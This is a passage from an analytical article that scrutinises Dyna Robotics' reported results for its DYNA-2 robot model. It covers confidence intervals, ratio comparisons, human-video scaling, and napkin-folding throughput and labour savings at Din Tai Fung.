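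Other figures from the launch were also reported out of context. topicqueue found that most coverage led with a rise in success from 20% to 80–90%, but that rise was for a single manufacturing task. The error was already in Dyna's release, which attributed the rise to "manufacturing tasks" in the plural.

### How far chance could have moved the pass rates

Any pass rate from a limited number of items is partly luck. A model that would pass 80% of the time in the long run can easily pass 26 times out of 30. To show how much room this leaves, statisticians calculate a confidence interval, a range of long-run pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For proportions, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

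(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This formula works well for small samples and never gives an interval that goes above 100%, unlike the simpler formula in most introductory textbooks.

The number of graded items is unknown, so the table covers several possibilities, assuming that each model produced the same number. For 30 items, it uses 26 passes for DYNA-2 and 14 for DYNA-1, the whole numbers closest to the reported rates. The last column combines the two models' intervals into one for the gap between their pass rates.

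| Items per model | DYNA-1 | DYNA-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30–64% | 70–95% | 16–58 points |
| 100 | 37–56% | 79–92% | 28–52 points |
| 1,000 | 43–49% | 85–89% | 37–45 points |

Even 30 items would be enough to conclude that DYNA-2 did better under the conditions of the test, but not by how much, and a gap of 16 points would mean something very different to a customer than a gap of 58. The fourfold fall in rejects is especially uncertain in a small test because it depends on the few items that DYNA-2 got wrong. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 11 with 30 items, and from about 2.4 to 7 with 100.

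The rounded percentages are weak evidence that the test probably covered more than a dozen items. If the operators graded the same number of items for each model, and Dyna divided passes by items and rounded to the nearest whole percent, the smallest number that gives both 87% and 46% is 39 (34 passes and 18 passes). The argument fails if the models had different numbers of items or if Dyna averaged the pass rates of several sites.

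The intervals also assume that the results for different items are independent, but a robot's results aren't. Napkins from the same wash are equally stiff, and if somebody bumps the camera, every fold until the next calibration will be off in the same direction. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of items in a batch and r measures how alike the items in a batch are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot folds 100 napkins in five batches of 20, and r is 0.2. The design effect is then 4.8, so the 100 napkins provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. A test of 100 items could therefore have a wider interval than the table shows for 30.

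### Why many items at one site say little about the next

A larger test at one restaurant narrows the intervals only for that restaurant. After a million napkins there, Dyna would know its pass rate almost exactly but would have learned very little about how much pass rates vary between restaurants.

Two sources of error add up here. If s is the standard deviation of the model's true pass rate from one site to another, and Dyna tests it on n items in total, spread evenly over k sites, the standard error of the average is approximately

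√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

Testing more items reduces only the second term; reducing the first requires more sites. Suppose DYNA-2's pass rate has a standard deviation of ten points across sites. With 1,000 items at one site, the first term contributes ten points and the second about one, so the standard error is about ten points. If Dyna spreads the same 1,000 items over ten sites, the standard error falls to about 3.3 points, though the test requires much more travel.

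A prospective customer faces even more uncertainty, because its own site will also differ from the average. Under the same assumption, a forecast for a new site based on one tested site has a standard error of about 14 points. Testing ten sites would reduce that to only about 10.5, but it would also show how much sites vary, which testing a single site can't do. The ten points assumed here are a guess, and Dyna has published nothing that would let anyone estimate the actual figure.

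The comparison between the models should carry over somewhat better than either pass rate. If both ran at the same site, as Dyna's description suggests, they worked in the same light and were judged by the same customer's standard. A strict customer lowers both pass rates, so part of that effect cancels out when the two are compared. But the gap still depends on the customer. In the example with the tolerances, the same two robots were 46 points apart for the strictest customer and ten points apart for the most lenient one.

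At Dyna's own facility, the gap between the two models was close to zero. At a new site that closely resembles it, with similar tables and cloth, both models might again pass nearly everything, so a customer would notice little benefit from DYNA-2. At a site less like the facility than the one in the test, DYNA-2 could fall well below 87%, and the gap could widen, or shrink again if the work became too hard for both models. A customer with an ordinary room and an undemanding standard therefore has reason to expect an improvement of less than 41 points.

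## The comparison on seven tasks

The test at customer sites may have covered only one kind of job. Dyna also ran a broader comparison on seven tasks, in which an early version of DYNA-2 had 1.55 times DYNA-1's success rate. Most of the public detail comes secondhand from Dyna's technical report, through a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted.

Dyna took three pre-training checkpoints of each model and post-trained them for the tasks. Both models had the same pre-training data, post-training data and hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). Across all tasks and checkpoints, DYNA-2's success rate was 1.55 times DYNA-1's, and its grade was 1.12 times as high. Dyna also compared the two models' results on the same task at the same pre-training step. DYNA-2 won 65% of these comparisons, lost 29% and tied 6%.

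Using three checkpoints per model reduces the effect of one lucky checkpoint on the result. But if each model's three checkpoints come from a single training run, they can't show how much the result would change if Dyna repeated the run.

gmagazine doesn't name the seven tasks or describe the grading scale. It does list jobs from a separate series of 14, such as first-aid kitting, rope tying and clearing trash trays, but doesn't connect them with this comparison. Dyna Robotics mentions chopping food and clearing workspaces among its head-to-head tests of the two models, so those may be two of the seven.

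### Why the ratios need the rates behind them

A ratio of 1.55 could describe two poor robots or a mediocre robot and a very good one. Both of these invented pairs of success rates produce it:

| DYNA-1 | DYNA-2 | Gain | Failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 11 points | from 80 to 69 |
| 60% | 93% | 33 points | from 40 to 7 |

In the first case, the new robot still fails more than two times out of three, and hardly any business would rent it. In the second, it avoids more than four-fifths of the old robot's failures. gmagazine gives no rates that would show which case is closer to the actual results. But DYNA-2 can't have succeeded more than 100% of the time, so the ratio implies that DYNA-1's success rate in this test was at most about 65%.

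Pooling seven tasks can hide which tasks improved. Suppose both models succeed 20% of the time on six tasks, and on the seventh DYNA-1 never succeeds while DYNA-2 succeeds 66% of the time. With equal numbers of attempts, DYNA-2's pooled success rate is 1.55 times DYNA-1's, even though only one task improved.

Another problem with the grade ratio is that it depends on where the scale starts. If DYNA-1 averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and DYNA-2 averages 3.36, the ratio is 1.12. Renumbering the same scale from 0 to 4 changes the averages to 2 and 2.36 and raises the ratio to 1.18, even though the robots' work is the same.

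It isn't suspicious that the grade rose so much less than the success rate. An average grade includes partial credit, while a success rate only counts attempts that reach some bar. Suppose that graders score 100 napkins from each robot and count a 4 or a 5 as a success:

| Grade | DYNA-1 | DYNA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 38 |
| Average grade | 3.40 | 3.81 |

DYNA-2 has 62 successes to DYNA-1's 40, a ratio of 1.55, and its average grade is 1.12 times DYNA-1's. Both published ratios could therefore come from one set of scores, with many of DYNA-1's failures just below the passing grade.

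### What Dyna may have paired

The 65% win rate can't come from comparing the models once for each combination of the seven tasks and three checkpoints. That would make 21 comparisons, of which 13 wins would round to 62% and 14 to 67%. Dyna must have left out some combinations or compared smaller units, such as individual attempts.

If it paired attempts, it probably compared their grades. Two attempts that graders mark only as success or failure tie whenever both succeed or both fail. If DYNA-1 succeeds with probability p on every task and DYNA-2 with probability 1.55p, the chance of a tie between independent attempts is

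1 − 2.55p + 3.1p²

This is at least 47% for any value of p. It could be lower if the success rates differed a lot between tasks, but 6% is far below 47%. A finer score would produce far fewer ties.

The 65% is also stronger evidence if it comes from more pairings. The smallest number that fits all three percentages is 17, with 11 wins, five losses and one tie. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 21% of the time, so 17 pairings would be weak evidence. With 170 independent pairings in the same proportions, equally good models would produce such a split less than once in 100,000 tests.

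DYNA-2 won 69% of the pairings, leaving out ties. A model that won every pairing on one task and half of those on the other six would win 57% overall. If there were many pairings, spread evenly over the tasks, a single task is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole gain.

DYNA-1's 29% could come from occasional wins on every task, which would mean little to a customer. But two tasks out of seven is also 29%, so DYNA-1 could have won consistently on two tasks and almost never on the other five. A customer who needed one of those two tasks would then be better off without the upgrade.

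### Success rate or quality pass rate?

Dyna Robotics describes the 1.55 figure as a ratio of "customer-quality" pass rates and reports 99.9% task success for both models. gmagazine describes the 1.55 as a ratio of success rates.

If "success" means completing the task regardless of quality, these statements can't all describe the same attempts, because if both models completed 99.9% of their tasks, the ratio of their success rates would be 1. Either success on the seven tasks included some standard of quality, or the 99.9% figure comes from other work.

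If the 1.55 is a ratio of quality pass rates, that contradiction disappears but another arises. Both models had pass rates near 100% in Dyna's own facility, but DYNA-1 can't have passed more than about 65% of the time in a test where DYNA-2's pass rate was 1.55 times as high. The near-100% results must therefore come from different conditions. They may describe jobs that Dyna had thoroughly trained both models to do, while the seven-task comparison used an early version of DYNA-2 and perhaps harder tasks.

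In its account of the technical report, gmagazine uses "success rate" for the seven tasks and "production criteria" for the customer sites, which suggests that the two tests had different standards. The article doesn't define success, though, so the term may include quality.

The number of attempts required is another reason to doubt that the 99.9% refers to the seven tasks. To report 99.9% after at least one failure, Dyna would have needed at least 667 attempts per model. That is about 32 attempts for each of the 21 combinations of task and pre-training stage, with only one failure in total. This is possible if the tasks were seven varieties of folding, but hard to believe for a mixture of tasks at three stages of pre-training. The 99.9% more likely describes one or more jobs that both models had mastered.

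The safest reading of the 1.55 is as a ratio of success rates on the seven tasks, by whatever definition of success Dyna used. It shouldn't be combined with the 99.9% to infer that DYNA-2 completes almost everything and also produces 55% more usable items.

### Is 1.55 a lower bound?

Dyna argues that 1.55 understates what a world-action model (WAM) can do, because engineers had tuned the training pipeline for DYNA-1, a vision-language-action model (VLA). For example, a learning rate that lets one network learn steadily might make the other overshoot good solutions.

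Let V(h) be the VLA's success rate with settings h, and W(h) the WAM's. Dyna measured both with the same settings, h₀. If h₀ is already the best choice for the VLA, further tuning can't improve V, while it may improve W. Therefore

W(best) / V(best) ≥ W(h₀) / V(h₀) = 1.55

where "best" means the best settings for each model separately. The DYNA-2 in the test was also an early version, which is another reason to expect more from a later one.

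The inequality depends on h₀ being the best choice for this DYNA-1. Dyna had been developing its pipeline since at least 2025, but this DYNA-1 started from a vision-language model that came out in October of that year. The shared pre-training data may also have differed from the data that engineers had chosen the settings for. Suppose DYNA-1 scored 40% and DYNA-2 62%, and separate tuning would have raised them to 50% and 70%. The ratio would then fall from 1.55 to 1.4, so 1.55 would not be a lower bound. The measured ratio also isn't a statistical bound, because a limited number of attempts can make it too high as easily as too low.

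Even perfect tuning would leave other differences between the models. Yu and colleagues complain that existing WAMs often vary several things at once (the video model, the connection between video and movements, the training signal and the way the model runs), so it is hard to tell which choice helped. Dyna's comparison has a similar problem.

"Matched pre-training data" can only refer to the data that Dyna supplied, because the two starting models had already learned from different material. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* presents the video model's head start in predicting change as the main reason to prefer WAMs. On that view, the comparison tests the difference between the starting models, so matching them would defeat its purpose.

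But one starting model can also be better than another for reasons unrelated to its type, such as better data. NVIDIA kept the training recipe, data and compute the same and found that starting from its Cosmos 3 checkpoint raised success on RoboLab, a robot benchmark, from 28.1% to 36.8%, a factor of 1.31. Yu and colleagues found a similarly large effect within one WAM framework. Training the video model on robot video and adapting it to predict frames in order raised success on a set of long simulated tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%, a factor of 1.43.

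The two results show that one VLA and one WAM aren't enough to rank the two designs, though neither shows how much of Dyna's 1.55 came from the starting model. Dyna could train several VLAs starting from different vision-language models and several WAMs starting from different video models. If the worst WAM still beat the best VLA, the case for the WAM design would be much stronger.

DYNA-1's starting model has about four billion weights. gmagazine gives no size for DYNA-2, but comparable WAMs are somewhat larger than that. Yu and colleagues start from a video model with five billion weights and add an action network. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a WAM with six billion. If DYNA-2 is in the same range, part of its advantage may come from a greater capacity to learn, which Dyna could also have given a VLA.

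**Training computation.** Dyna Robotics says that it matched the number of training steps, but one step can take much more computation for a model that also predicts video. By a common rule of thumb, training a transformer takes six operations per weight per token. Suppose a VLA with four billion weights processes 1,000 tokens per training example, and a WAM with six billion weights processes 3,000 because it also handles future frames. The VLA needs about 24 trillion operations per example and the WAM about 108 trillion, or 4.5 times as many.

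The extra cost of training a WAM matters to a developer with a fixed budget, who could spend the difference on a larger VLA or a longer training run, but not to a restaurant, because Dyna pays for the training. The VLA might still not catch up, since it learns from human video only through the movement labels, while a WAM also learns from the frames. Learning more from the same hour of video is an advantage of the WAM design, even if it costs more.

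The compute a model uses while the robot is working also matters. Yan and colleagues' model can produce only movements, which is fast, or generate predicted futures along with them, so users can trade speed against success without retraining it. DYNA-2 produces only movements. If it reacted faster or slower than DYNA-1 in the seven-task test, that difference could have changed the results, and equal training settings wouldn't correct for it.

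Dyna's lower-bound argument is therefore reasonable as a claim about tuning. It suggests that Dyna could improve DYNA-2's results by fitting the pipeline to the model. It doesn't show that WAMs in general are at least 1.55 times as good as VLAs, because a better, larger or longer-trained VLA might narrow the gap.

### Disturbances while chopping and clearing

Dyna Robotics also reports that DYNA-2 recovered from physical disturbances without human help during dexterous work such as chopping food and clearing workspaces, while "the VLA baseline" needed a person to get it going again. Electronics For You's *Humanoid robots learn physical skills from human videos* takes this baseline to be the earlier model, DYNA-1, which is the natural reading because the claim appears in a list of head-to-head tests against DYNA-1.

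Dyna doesn't say what the disturbances were. Someone might have nudged an arm, moved the food or put a plate back in a cleared space, and these require different responses. A nudged arm only has to return to its path, but if a cucumber rolls away, the robot has to detect that its next cut would miss, put the cucumber back and find where it left off.

Dyna adds that the baseline "failed in a single loop". This could mean it failed during its first pass through the task, or it got stuck repeating the same movements. The second reading would fit a common weakness of robots that learn from demonstrations. After a disturbance, the scene may look to the robot like an earlier stage of the task, so it repeats the movement for that stage, ends up in the same place and tries again.

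DYNA-1's failure here is a little surprising, because recovery from mistakes was one of its main selling points in 2025. But the DYNA-1 tested here may not have had the 2025 version's reward-model training for chopping or clearing, especially if Dyna trained both models only on matched demonstrations. In that case, the comparison shows that DYNA-2 recovers better without special training, but not that it recovers better than a DYNA-1 trained with all of Dyna's usual methods.

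The release also doesn't give the number of trials, and a few recoveries are weak evidence of reliability. If a robot recovers from all ten disturbances in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A more useful test would apply the same disturbances to both robots at the same stages of the task, dozens of times, and count how often each needed help.

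### The 133% gain in instruction following

In the last result on its list, Dyna Robotics reports that DYNA-2's "video co-training algorithm" improved scores by 133% on tasks in which a robot has to make different movements depending on a user's command. Co-training means training the network to predict video and movements together.

An increase of 133% means the new score was 2.33 times the old one. A robot would improve by that much if it went from following three commands in ten to seven in ten, or from three in 100 to seven in 100. The release omits the underlying scores, as it does for the 1.55.

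It is also unclear what Dyna compared DYNA-2 with. The result appears under a heading about improvements over VLAs, but Dyna credits the training method rather than the whole model. This wording suggests that Dyna compared DYNA-2 with a version trained without video prediction. According to gmagazine, Dyna built such versions for other tests.

If that was the comparison, the 133% is weak evidence of whether DYNA-2 follows instructions better than DYNA-1. In DYNA-2, the written instruction reaches the action network only through the video network. To predict what happens after "lift the cup" and after "push the cup", the video network must represent the difference between the two instructions, and the action network can use that. Without video prediction, the video network has to learn to pass the instruction on from the movement data alone. Removing video training could therefore make DYNA-2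 much worse at following instructions, even if a VLA without video training does well.

DYNA-1 might do well against DYNA-2 on such tasks, since even Ye and colleagues, who favour WAMs, say that VLAs handle new words well. A fair test would give both models the same commands in the same scenes and score the choice of action separately from how well the robot carried it out, because DYNA-1 could be better at choosing the action but worse at performing it.

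## Does more human video explain the gain?

DYNA-2 has a different design from DYNA-1, and Dyna also pre-trained it on more than a million hours of first-person human video. *机器人AI模型DYNA-2登场* (2026), a news item on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), opens with the million hours and a task success rate as high as 90%, and later gives the 87% and 46% pass rates from the customer's site. A reader could easily conclude that the video explained the higher pass rate.

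More human video may well have helped. Dyna's experiments show that it makes DYNA-2 better at learning tasks on robots, but Dyna hasn't published a test at a customer site that compares models trained on different amounts of video. DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 also probably learned from the same data before the site test. If so, the 41-point gap is evidence about the type of model.

### From 1,000 hours to a million

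Dyna built four training sets, of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Each set contains all the smaller ones, and the mix of sources is the same in all four. If the mix had varied, a larger set might also have had a larger share of kitchen footage, for example, and any improvement could have come from that rather than from the extra hours.

Dyna pre-trained one model on each of the four sets and tested the models in two ways. Before they had learned from any robot data, it compared their predicted movements with recorded ones on 39 robot tasks. It then post-trained each model on 14 tasks, with at most ten hours of robot data per task, and ran the models on real robots. Some robots had simple grippers, some had five-fingered hands, and one was a semi-humanoid prototype. The table combines results from topicqueue and from trade-press summaries of Dyna's technical report.

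| Hours of human video | Prediction error on robot data | Mean score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

The prediction error is the average squared difference between predicted and recorded movements, so lower is better. Dyna fitted a power law to it:

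E(D) = 0.306 · D^(−0.0713)

where D is the number of hours. According to this formula, every tenfold increase in video cuts the error by 15%. The measured cuts were 3%, 29% and 6%. Dyna Robotics describes the improvement as smooth and predictable, but most of it came in one step, between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Four points with a step in the middle are a weak basis for predicting what happens at ten million hours, which is where the company wants to go next.

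The general trend is easier to believe, because other groups have found it too. *EgoScale* (2026) reports steady gains from human video up to about 20,000 hours, and the model's prediction error closely tracked performance on real robots. The Chinese company JD saw no levelling off between roughly 5,300 and 53,000 hours, as topicqueue notes, though its model also learned from more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations. The *EgoScale* model is a VLA, like DYNA-1, so human video can improve VLAs too. A fair comparison between DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 therefore has to train both on the same amount of human video.

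### How much of the last gain came from one key

Increasing the human video from 100,000 hours to a million raised the mean score by eight points. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox key task, which gained 90 points, contributed 6.4 of those eight (90/14). The other 13 tasks rose from an average of about 48% to about 50%. The million-hour model was the best of the four on nine tasks, so on some of the other five Dyna could have used a tenth of the video or less without lowering the score.

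The earlier gains were spread across more tasks. The mean rose from 20% to 45% over the first three sets while the key stayed at zero, so all of that rise came from the other tasks. For most of these tasks, the first 100,000 hours seem to have helped much more than the next 900,000.

A jump from 0% to 90% can come from gradual improvement if a task has several steps that all have to work. The robot has to grip the key, line it up, push it in and turn it. If each step works half the time, all four work about 6% of the time, and a short test could easily record no successes. If each step works 97% of the time, the robot turns the key in about 89% of attempts. Going from 50% to 97% on each step is still a big improvement. It isn't clear whether Dyna repeated the post-training to check that the result wasn't luck.

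The scores for the key and the bottle cap are all multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts per model. If so, the rise from 40% to 50% on the bottle cap is one extra success. The rise from zero successes to nine on the key is far too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts, but the true success rate of the model that scored nine could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

A threshold of this kind doesn't fit the customer-site result very well, because DYNA-1 seems to have had little trouble finishing its work, but the quality was too low. Another of Dyna's measurements is more relevant to quality. On 100 hours of human video kept out of training, the average squared error fell by only 12% from the smallest training set to the largest, but the share of predictions within a tight tolerance of the real movement rose by 51%, from 1.7% to 2.6%. More video therefore seems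 to help most with precision, and a crooked fold is usually a failure of precision. This is probably the best reason to think that the million hours contributed to the 87%, but it is a modest one, because the share was still small and the test used human movements rather than a robot's.

### Where "20% to 80–90%" comes from

topicqueue found that the often-quoted rise in success from 20% to 80–90% was on a single manufacturing task. The mean score on the 14 tasks also started at 20%, but it rose to 53%.

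网易 mentions manufacturing further down, but its opening sentence presents the top of the range as DYNA-2's general success rate. Apart from the key and the drink, the 14 tasks averaged about 47% even with a million hours of video. Somebody who reads 网易's opening sentence next to the 87% pass rate might think that two separate tests had put the model at almost 90%.

Picking out one task also tends to exaggerate the gain, because the best result from a series of short tests usually includes some luck. For example, a robot with a true success rate of 70% will score 80% or more in ten attempts about 38% of the time. With 14 tasks, at least one will nearly always have done better than it would on a second try. The manufacturing result may still be real. Because Dyna kept the post-training data the same, it is a fair illustration of what more pre-training can do, but customers shouldn't expect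 the same result on their own jobs.

### Adding video without action labels

Because DYNA-2 also learns to predict frames, it can use video that has no action labels. Dyna measured what this adds by fixing the labelled video at 50,000 hours and adding only unlabelled video:

| Unlabelled hours added | Error on unseen robot data | Error on human data, relative to no added video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 100% |
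| 1,000 | 0.245 | 101% |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 103% |
| 50,000 | 0.120 | 104% |

The error on robot data fell by about 65%, while the error on human data rose slightly. If the extra video had made the model better at everything, both errors should have fallen. The model seems to have learned something about motion that applies to grippers as well as human hands, such as how a lid turns or a cloth drops. The 50,000 labelled hours probably already covered human movements well.

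The starting error of 0.340 is suspiciously high, given that the model with only 1,000 hours of video in the earlier experiment had an error of 0.180. The likely reason is that the models in that experiment learned to predict frames as well as movements from the start, while the 0.340 model learned only movements. This fits another of Dyna's tests, in which models that learned both did better than movement-only models on all 39 robot tasks, whatever the amount of labelled data. Part of the drop from 0.340 therefore probably comes from introducing frame prediction, and only the rest from the added hours of video.

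When Dyna added 750,000 hours of unlabelled video to 250,000 labelled hours, the error fell by 16%, from 0.10 to 0.084. Unlabelled video evidently helps developers most when they have few labels.

Other researchers have also transferred knowledge from unlabelled human video to robots. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a model that infers its own codes for the actions in a video and uses them in place of the missing labels. After further training on a small amount of robot data, the model could predict how a scene would respond to a robot's actions. A VLA like DYNA-1 can't learn from the unlabelled video, so although this experiment is about data, it also gives some support to DYNA-2's design.

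### New bodies and new places

The added-video experiment tests transfer from human bodies to robot bodies. A customer's site poses a different problem, because the robot's body stays the same while the light, table and cloth change. DYNA-1 passed nearly 100% of the time in Dyna's own facility, so it could already control its grippers.

The robot recordings came from rooms the models had never seen, so some of the improvement may reflect better handling of unfamiliar surroundings. The experiment can't separate this from better handling of an unfamiliar body, because the body and the room changed together. Dyna could test this by scoring the same models on videos of people in buildings that don't appear in the training data. If unlabelled video reduced the error there too, it would be helping with new places.

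There are decent reasons to think it does. The footage shows people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, presumably in many rooms, and robots generally cope better with new places when their training data cover more of them. *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a limited number of human demonstrations to a small robot dataset nearly doubled performance in unseen environments, with only a small loss in familiar ones. Dyna's result looks similar: the two models did equally well in familiar settings, but DYNA-2 did nearly twice as well at customer sites. However, Doriwala and colleagues compared training with and without human demonstrations, whereas Dyna compared two types of model.

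Dyna's experiments and the site test also differ in the amount of robot data. With at most ten hours of robot data per task, the million-hour model averaged 53%, far below the near-perfect results in Dyna's facility. The models sent to the customer must have had an easier job or much more post-training. Human video probably matters most when robot data are scarce, so a gain in the 14-task experiment could shrink once a model has trained on one fold for hundreds of hours.

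Dyna also expects the robot's shape to affect how much it benefits from human video. In the TMTPost interview, Jason Ma says that what a model learns from people transfers better the more the robot resembles a person. This is one reason the company chose a semi-humanoid on a wheeled base for its newer robot. The same video might therefore help a stationary pair of arms less.

### Which DYNA-2 ran at the customer's site

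Dyna hasn't said which DYNA-2 checkpoint it tested at the customer sites or how many hours of video that checkpoint was trained on. The release lists the 87% and 46% among comparisons with "matched training steps and datasets", which suggests that both models had the same pre-training data. But the summaries of the technical report mention matched pre-training data for the seven-task comparison, which used an early DYNA-2. For the customer sites, they mention only an equal post-training budget.

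It makes a big difference which description is right. Let P(type, D) be the pass rate at the site for a type of model pre-trained on data D, and write D₁ for DYNA-1's data and D₂ for DYNA-2's. The gap then has two parts:

87 − 46 = [P(WAM, D₂) − P(VLA, D₂)] + [P(VLA, D₂) − P(VLA, D₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model from a VLA to a WAM, including the switch to a different starting network. The second is the effect of giving the VLA more or better data. If the data is matched, D₁ and D₂ are the same, so the second bracket is zero and the change of model accounts for all 41 points. If DYNA-1 instead had far less video, and would have passed 70% of the time with DYNA-2's data, the change of model would account for 17 points and the data for 24.

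Matched data is the more likely reading, because the release applies that description to the whole list. If so, the DYNA-1 in the test was probably not the exact model in use in laundromats at the time, since Dyna would have had to retrain it on the new data. If the DYNA-2 in the test was also the early version, it may have been trained on much less than a million hours of video, and Dyna would have gotten the 87% before using all of its video.

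Some outside evidence supports the idea that the type of model matters in unfamiliar places. Ye and colleagues report that their own WAM, DreamZero, generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as VLAs did, without Dyna's million hours.

Even with matched data, the amount of video could have influenced the gap. A WAM learns from every frame, so it may need a lot of footage before it outperforms the other model. With 1,000 hours, the two models might have done equally badly at the customer's site. In that case, the million hours would partly explain DYNA-2's 87% pass rate, even though DYNA-1 had them too.

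Dyna already has most of what it would need to test this. It could post-train its four models, which were pre-trained on 1,000 to a million hours of human video, on the same napkin data and run them at a site new to all of them, along with four VLAs, one pre-trained on each of the same video sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 82% and 87%, it would need about 820 napkins per model, or more if napkins from the same batch tend to fail together. At the speed of DYNA-1's 24-hour run in 2025, each model would take about a day to fold that many.

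## Napkin folding at Din Tai Fung and what a higher pass rate is worth

Din Tai Fung, a restaurant chain from Taipei, is the best-documented commercial customer for Dyna's napkin-folding robots. Faisal reports that in early runs the robots folded about 480 napkins in an 18-hour shift, against a target of 1,500. Later runs met the target, and the robots began rolling out at the chain in August 2026 after folding nearly 1,600 a day.

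These are counts of napkins rather than pass rates, and it is unclear how many had to be refolded. But they give a realistic working speed for a robot in a restaurant, which can be used to estimate how much labour a higher pass rate saves.

### From 135 seconds per napkin to about 40

Averaged over an 18-hour shift, the robot took 135 seconds per napkin in the early runs. The target was 43 seconds. The later figure is harder to convert because Faisal gives it per day, and a robot's working day can vary in length. According to heise online, Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in regular operation.

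| Run | Napkins | Hours | Napkins per hour | Seconds per napkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1's 24-hour run in 2025 | 850 | 24 | 35 | 102 |
| Early runs for Din Tai Fung | 480 | 18 | 27 | 135 |
| Target | 1,500 | 18 | 83 | 43 |
| Later runs, if a day is 16 hours | 1,600 | 16 | 100 | 36 |
| Later runs, if a day is 18 hours | 1,600 | 18 | 89 | 41 |
| Later runs, if a day is 24 hours | 1,600 | 24 | 67 | 54 |

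A 24-hour day is unlikely, because at that pace the robot would fold only 1,200 napkins in 18 hours and miss the target. The simplest reading is that the shifts stayed the same length and throughput rose about 3.3-fold.

The early runs were slower than DYNA-1's 24-hour run. At the pace of that run, the robot would have folded about 640 napkins in 18 hours instead of 480. The restaurant's fold may have been harder, or the robot may have stopped more often. Even 640 is less than half the target, so the robot was far too slow for this customer despite having just set a record for unattended folding.

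The target of 1,500 napkins a day looks like what one large restaurant needs. Restaurant Business' *At Din Tai Fung, the little things add up* describes restaurants that seat up to 400 customers. At one napkin per guest, 1,500 napkins would cover 400 seats almost four times. If the chain set the target that way, a robot that folded 3,000 napkins a day would be worth little more to a single restaurant than one that folded 1,500.

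### How much of the gain came from the model

Faisal doesn't say which model folded the napkins in which run. The timing of the later runs fits DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics announced on 10 August. But in the announcement, Dyna says the robots it already had in restaurants run DYNA-1. Even if Dyna switched models between the early and later runs, it probably changed other things too.

If the restaurant counted only acceptable napkins and the robot attempted the same number per shift, raising the pass rate from 46% to 87% would increase its output from 480 to about 910. To reach 1,600, it would also have to attempt about 1.8 times as many napkins. If the restaurant counted every finished napkin, good or bad, the whole increase came from higher throughput.

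A better model can raise throughput, for example by catching a corner on the first try, and so can fewer stoppages. At 40.5 seconds each, 480 napkins take only 5.4 hours. If the robot was already that fast in the early runs but stood idle for the other 12.6 hours, Dyna could have reached 1,600 without folding any faster. That is an extreme case, but idle time probably explains some of the early shortfall, since York Yang emphasizes remote debugging so heavily in an account of ten months in production.

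Hardware matters too. In the TMTPost interview, Jason Ma says a small robot with five degrees of freedom (independent directions in which it can move) can manage only simple grasps, however good its model is. He wants each new version of the hardware to build on lessons from training and deployment. A gripper that separates two napkins more reliably would raise the count with any model.

Procedure is the easiest thing to change. Staff might learn to put the stack where the gripper finds the top edge at once. If this saved ten seconds per napkin, a robot that takes 135 seconds per napkin would fold only 38 more in an 18-hour shift, while one that takes 50 seconds would fold 324 more. Small improvements therefore add much more output once the robot is already fairly fast, and the last few can raise the daily count enough to look like a breakthrough.

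Dyna could measure how much of the threefold gain came from the model by running DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 for a few shifts each on the current hardware, with the same staff and napkins. Until it does, the results are good evidence that Dyna can make a deployment work, but weaker evidence that DYNA-2 caused the gain.

Dyna hasn't said that Din Tai Fung was the unnamed customer in the test that produced the 87% and 46% pass rates. If Dyna collected training data at the restaurant between the early and later runs, the later runs weren't zero-shot.

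### Labour saved per hour

Suppose a restaurant needs N napkins and a person takes h seconds to fold one. Folding them all by hand takes Nh seconds. If a robot folds them instead, somebody still has to inspect every napkin, at s seconds each, and refold the ones that fail. With a pass rate of q, that work takes Ns + (1 − q)Nh seconds. The labour saved is the difference:

Nh − Ns − (1 − q)Nh = N(qh − s)

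The robot saves the time a person would have spent folding the napkins that pass, minus the time a person spends inspecting all of them. In the later runs at Din Tai Fung, it attempted about 88 napkins an hour. At that rate, if a person needs 25 seconds to fold a napkin and 3 seconds to inspect one, DYNA-1's 46% pass rate saves about 12 minutes of work per hour, and DYNA-2's 87% saves about 27.

This calculation is only an illustration, because Dyna hasn't named the task in the customer-site test, the folding and inspection times are assumptions, and both models are given the same speed. The 25 seconds imply that the robot works at about 60% of a person's speed. Dyna reported the same ratio in 2025, but the person in that comparison seems to have taken about a minute per napkin.

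The labour saved rises by a factor of 2.2, more than the pass rate itself (1.89), because the inspection takes the same time for either model. Other assumptions change the result a lot:

| Seconds to fold by hand | Seconds to inspect | Saved per hour at 46% | Saved per hour at 87% | Saved per hour at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 12 min | 27 min | 32 min |
| 25 | 10 | 2 min | 17 min | 22 min |
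| 10 | 3 | 2 min | 8 min | 10 min |
| 60 | 3 | 36 min | 72 min | 83 min |

In the second row, the inspector has to pick up each napkin and look at both sides. DYNA-1 then saves almost nothing, and DYNA-2 saves about eight times as much. In the last row, DYNA-2 saves more than an hour of work per hour because the robot is faster than the person.

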